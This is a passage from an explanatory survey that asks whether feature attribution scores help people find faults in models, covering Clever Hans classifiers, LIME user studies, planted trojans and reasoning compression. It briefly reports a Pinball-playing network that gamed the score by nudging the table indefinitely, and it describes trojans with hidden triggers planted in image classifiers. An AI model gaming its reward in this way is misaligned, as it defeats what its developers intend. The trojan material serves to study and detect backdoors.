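Evaluation remains a problem even without the trained replacement. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores favoured the slightly altered versions of known circuits that best reproduced the model's behaviour on new examples. On the Greater-Than task, in which a model must complete a range of years with a later year, the scores ranked 4.4% of pairs of altered circuits wrongly when activations from other prompts replaced the parts outside the circuit, and 53.4% when zeros replaced them. How absence is defined therefore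 affects scores for circuits as much as scores for inputs. It matters less for the Dallas swap and the single-neuron test, because in those experiments the researchers left the rest of the network in place and observed the model's answer directly.

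## Do the scores help people find faults in a model?

An attribution score can describe a model incompletely and still lead someone to a fault in it. A developer who sees a bright patch on a heatmap can remove that part of the image and run the model again to find out whether the patch mattered. Researchers can test directly whether scores help by giving a model a known fault and checking whether the scores reveal it, or whether people reading them notice it. Early reports described impressive finds in individual models, but the controlled tests that followed were much less encouraging.

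### The horse classifier and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both recognised horses well, but layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave very different heatmaps for the two models on some pictures. The network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was brightest in the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

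Edits to the pictures confirmed the suspicion raised by the heatmap. When the researchers cut out the tag, the Fisher vector model became much less confident that the picture showed a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Neither edit relies on LRP, so the conclusion would hold even if LRP were a poor method.

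The network also had a fault, which the researchers missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. It accepts only square pictures, so software pads the borders of non-square ones. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat this padding as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers found the fault only with SpRAy, a method that groups similar heatmaps so that a person can check a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

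Another of their examples is a network that plays the video game Pinball. The heatmaps didn't highlight the flippers, so the researchers knew that the network wasn't using them, but they had to watch the games to learn what it did instead. It moved the ball through a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then kept nudging the table so that the ball scored indefinitely.

### Huskies, wolves and email headers

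In the best-known study of people using the scores, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, including a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf. The students were asked whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then asked again after seeing the same pictures with LIME explanations.

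| Students (out of 27) who | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the model | 10 | 3 |
| named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

Almost half of the students had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation. Some of the others might have thought of it on a second look, and the study had no group that saw the pictures twice without LIME. All the students had also taken a course in machine learning, so they knew that a model can rely on the wrong cue.

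A second experiment involved people without such training. A classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94.0% accurate on its own test set but only 57.3% accurate on websites about the same subjects. It had learned to use email headers and authors' names. Crowdworkers read LIME explanations for ten posts and marked words they thought the model should ignore. The researchers then retrained the model without those words and repeated the process twice. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy on the websites improved, although the workers had never seen them. No comparison group saw only the posts, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from LIME. The fault also suited the method, because it consisted of individual words that the researchers could delete.

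### Features that a model has to use

People can check a heatmap only if they know what the model relies on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) solved this problem by changing the data. They took photographs of two bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. Then they altered every picture that had one of the two labels, by adding a watermark or pixel noise, or by changing the blur, brightness or hue of part of the picture. A model can do reliably better than chance on such data only by using the alteration.

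The researchers trained 100 networks in this way, and 70% of them were over 95% accurate. For these networks, almost all of the attribution should fall inside the region that the alteration can affect. The researchers measured the share that did:

share = Σ |sᵢ| inside the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to 1. SHAP did best. On average, it put 69% of its total score in a region that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from randomly scattered scores. Its results depended heavily on the type of alteration and were best for watermarks. SHAP also did better on larger watermarks than on smaller ones, but developers most need help with the faults they can't see.

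The methods often located a watermark when it was there but didn't show when its absence mattered. A network can put an unmarked picture in the second class because the watermark is missing. LIME can't easily detect this, because it works by removing parts of the picture, and removing an empty corner doesn't add a watermark.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on attention weights, which some researchers read as importance scores for words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on these articles. But the articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention, so the attention weights barely singled them out. One likely reason is that the network's earlier layers had mixed information from neighbouring words before it computed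 the attention weights.

Bilodeau and colleagues found similar results in their experiments on spurious features, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it on a real model, by training another model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights that feature.

### Hidden triggers

A trojan is a fault that someone plants in a model so that a particular trigger produces a wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A smiley emoji, for example, made the model answer "bullfrog" for 95.8% of the pictures it was added to, and a fork in the scene made it answer "cicada" for 30.8%. They then applied 16 attribution methods to pictures that contained a small patch as the trigger,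 and measured how well each method's attribution map correlated with the patch's position. Most of the methods did not clearly beat an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

The result depends on the measure. By the average difference per pixel, most of the methods beat the edge detector, but all except one did worse than a blank map. A map can do worse than a blank one by this measure and still show the patch clearly. The patch covers 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture, or about 8%, so a blank map is wrong only on those pixels and has an average error of 0.082. A map that gives the patch a score of 0.5 and every other pixel 0.05 has an average error of 0.087, even though the patch is ten times as bright as its surroundings.

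A more serious limitation is that a heatmap can highlight a trigger, such as a fork, only if the user already has a picture containing it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested feature synthesis, in which software generates images that push the model towards a chosen answer. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that crowdworkers using the best of these methods picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In that competition, one team used an improved version to identify all four secret triggers, including a carrot and a chair.

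### Whether people notice

An attribution map can highlight a fault without anyone acting on it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures of birds pasted onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, so it had clearly learned to use them. The attribution maps emphasised the background. Their similarity to the expected map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. However, each expected map was partly based on the method's own map of the background, which tends to raise the score. Compared with a plain outline of the background, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. Zhou and colleagues object to both comparisons because a network trained on these pictures can also recognise the animals without the background, so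 a correct map could highlight the animals too.

In the human part of the study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures with each model's predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The model that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. A normal model got 4, 4 and 3. Many participants noticed that the background-reliant model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but they did not firmly reject that model.

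They did reject models with other faults, such as wrong labels in the training data, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps looked similar whether a picture had the right or wrong label in training, so they could hardly have helped with mislabelled pictures. The researchers point out that people might rely less on the predictions in a subject they know nothing about.

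### X-rays with a hospital tag

In medicine, for example, one model for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites that case and builds a controlled version of it. The researchers used models that estimate a patient's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, and added a hospital's tag to every training picture from the pre-puberty group. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

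On X-rays with the tag, the four attribution methods tested highlighted it in the faulty model, and their maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to the correct map. But the maps for a normal model, which ignored the tag, also resembled that map, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. A doctor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore suspect a sound model. Guided Backpropagation scored highest for both models, as expected from a method that tends to outline whatever is in the picture. When the hidden cue was a blurred background rather than the tag, all four methods performed poorly, even on pictures with the blur.

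The researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers. They warned only some of the participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means the participant would "definitely" recommend the model.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
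| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad made people slightly more cautious about the faulty model than no explanation did, but their median answer was 3, which is undecided. Only people who had received a warning and used TCAV rejected the model. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "striped", so users have to suspect a cue before they can test for it.

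*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposed a way to compare types of explanation on this task. The method tests whether explanations of a faulty model differ from those of a normal one. This is a reasonable test of how much information an explanation contains, but a hospital that buys a model usually has no fault-free copy to compare it with.

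Another common way to judge heatmaps is to compare them with what experts would mark. Zhou and colleagues, and Sarpong and Commey, warn that agreement with people does not show that a map reflects the model. If the model relies on the hospital tag, an accurate map will highlight the tag and differ from a radiologist's markings, and a map that matches those markings will hide the fault. The danger is greater if doctors use the map to defend a decision, and Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their decisions.

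### Predicting the model's answers

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people do this, using over 2,100 responses from 32 students. One model classified film reviews, and another used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted a model's answers after seeing examples without explanations, then again after seeing explanations. The study included equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, so a student couldn't do well just by knowing the true answer.

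| Data | Accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 70.7% | +11.3 points | 0.014 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 point | 0.834 |

Of the five types of explanation, only LIME had a clear benefit on either kind of data. This result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers made ten such comparisons. If none of the explanations had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 13% chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.014. The results for the two kinds of data may differ because a few columns have fairly steady effects while a word's effect depends on its neighbours, but the study didn't test this. The students' ratings of the explanations also didn't predict which ones helped them.

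Larger studies of image classifiers gave mixed results too. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that attribution maps helped people no more than showing them the most similar training pictures. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, teams of the AI and a person who saw the maps did worse than the AI alone. The automatic measures researchers use to rank attribution methods were poor predictors of how well these teams performed. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested 1,150 people in three realistic situations and found that each method's usefulness varied widely from one situation to another.

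These studies are several years old, and most of them concern small image classifiers. Some newer work replaces the human participants with a second model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model, with the same architecture as the original language model, to predict the original's answers. It then measures how much the predictions improve when the second model is also given the highest-scoring input features. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanations. For instance, a capable model might work out the answer itself, which Hase and Bansal had to prevent their students from doing.

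### Faults that need two conditions

The tag, the snow and the email headers are each a part of the input that a person can point to, remove and test. Some of the trojans that Casper and colleagues planted depend instead on a combination of features. For example, a green star made their model answer "orangutan", but only when it appeared on a picture of a wallet. During training, the researchers had also added the star to other pictures without changing the labels, so that the model would learn the combination.

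In an idealised version, the "orangutan" output is an AND of the star and the wallet, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. A developer who sees the star's high score might suspect that stars make the model misclassify pictures, paste one onto a picture of a car, see no effect and drop the idea. The scores identified an input involved in the fault, but the obvious follow-up test missed the fault because the car picture had no wallet. The developer would have found it by trying the star on several kinds of picture, or by calculating the double difference for the star and the wallet.

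A common way to check scores is to remove the highest-scoring inputs one at a time. Zhou and colleagues object that this can also mislead a developer when inputs are redundant, as in an OR. If a picture had two source tags and either was enough for the answer "horse", removing the first would not change the answer, so the test would wrongly show that tag to be irrelevant.

The scores can help a developer who already suspects a particular, visible input, provided that some test pictures contain it and an edit confirms the result. They help much less when the fault is that the model combines harmless inputs wrongly, and a person would have to guess the combination before testing it.

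### When a ranking is enough

Other uses don't require anyone to interpret the scores. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes time and computing power. Developers can shorten this reasoning by taking examples of it, deleting the tokens scored as least important, and training the model on the shortened versions. They use the scores only to choose which tokens to keep.

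Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, rank the tokens with two scores. The first, necessity, is the drop in the log probability of the correct answer when the model loses its internal state for token i:

necessityᵢ = log p(answer | full reasoning) − log p(answer | state of token i set to zero)

The second, sufficiency, is the rise in the log probability when the model gets that state but none of the other reasoning. Calculating both scores exactly would take a separate run for every token. The researchers instead approximate necessity by multiplying each internal state by its gradient, much as gradient × input does for pixels, and use a similar formula for sufficiency. Two backward passes cover all the tokens. In a test on 100 mathematics problems, the two scores' rankings of the tokens were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07,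 so the final score combines them.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B generated 21.3% less text after training on the shortened examples, and its accuracy fell by 2.4%. The strongest competing method, which ranks tokens with a separate model, reduced the text by 20.0% and accuracy by 4.3%. A ranking based on attention weights reduced accuracy by 35.1%. On a harder set of problems, two models became slightly more accurate with the new method.

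Imperfect scores can still be useful for this task, because the model adapts to the missing tokens during retraining and its accuracy on new problems soon reveals a bad ranking. The scores also come from the model's internal states, so the results don't show that an ordinary saliency map would work as well.

### Reporting the scores

A reader can't judge a published heatmap without knowing how it was made. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attribution scores. They present it as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, not an agreed standard.

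| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | the model and the exact output explained; what counts as an input feature, and any smoothing or clipping of the map; the baseline |
| The method | how absence is defined; the path or sampling procedure; which axioms hold; the approximation error and random seeds |
| The evidence | the result of a randomisation test; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known weaknesses that apply |

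Their examples show that a report can be short. One report covers a credit model with 14 columns, explained by exact interventional SHAP scores with 1,000 reference cases. Under known weaknesses, it notes that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 and that the scores understate their joint effect.

The checklist would settle many disputes caused by studies using different baselines or definitions of absence. But none of its ten items requires a test for interactions or evidence that the scores helped anyone. A study of the orangutan trojan could meet all ten and still report ½ for the star and ½ for the wallet, without mentioning that neither has any effect alone. Adding the double difference for the few highest-scoring pairs would take only a few extra runs.
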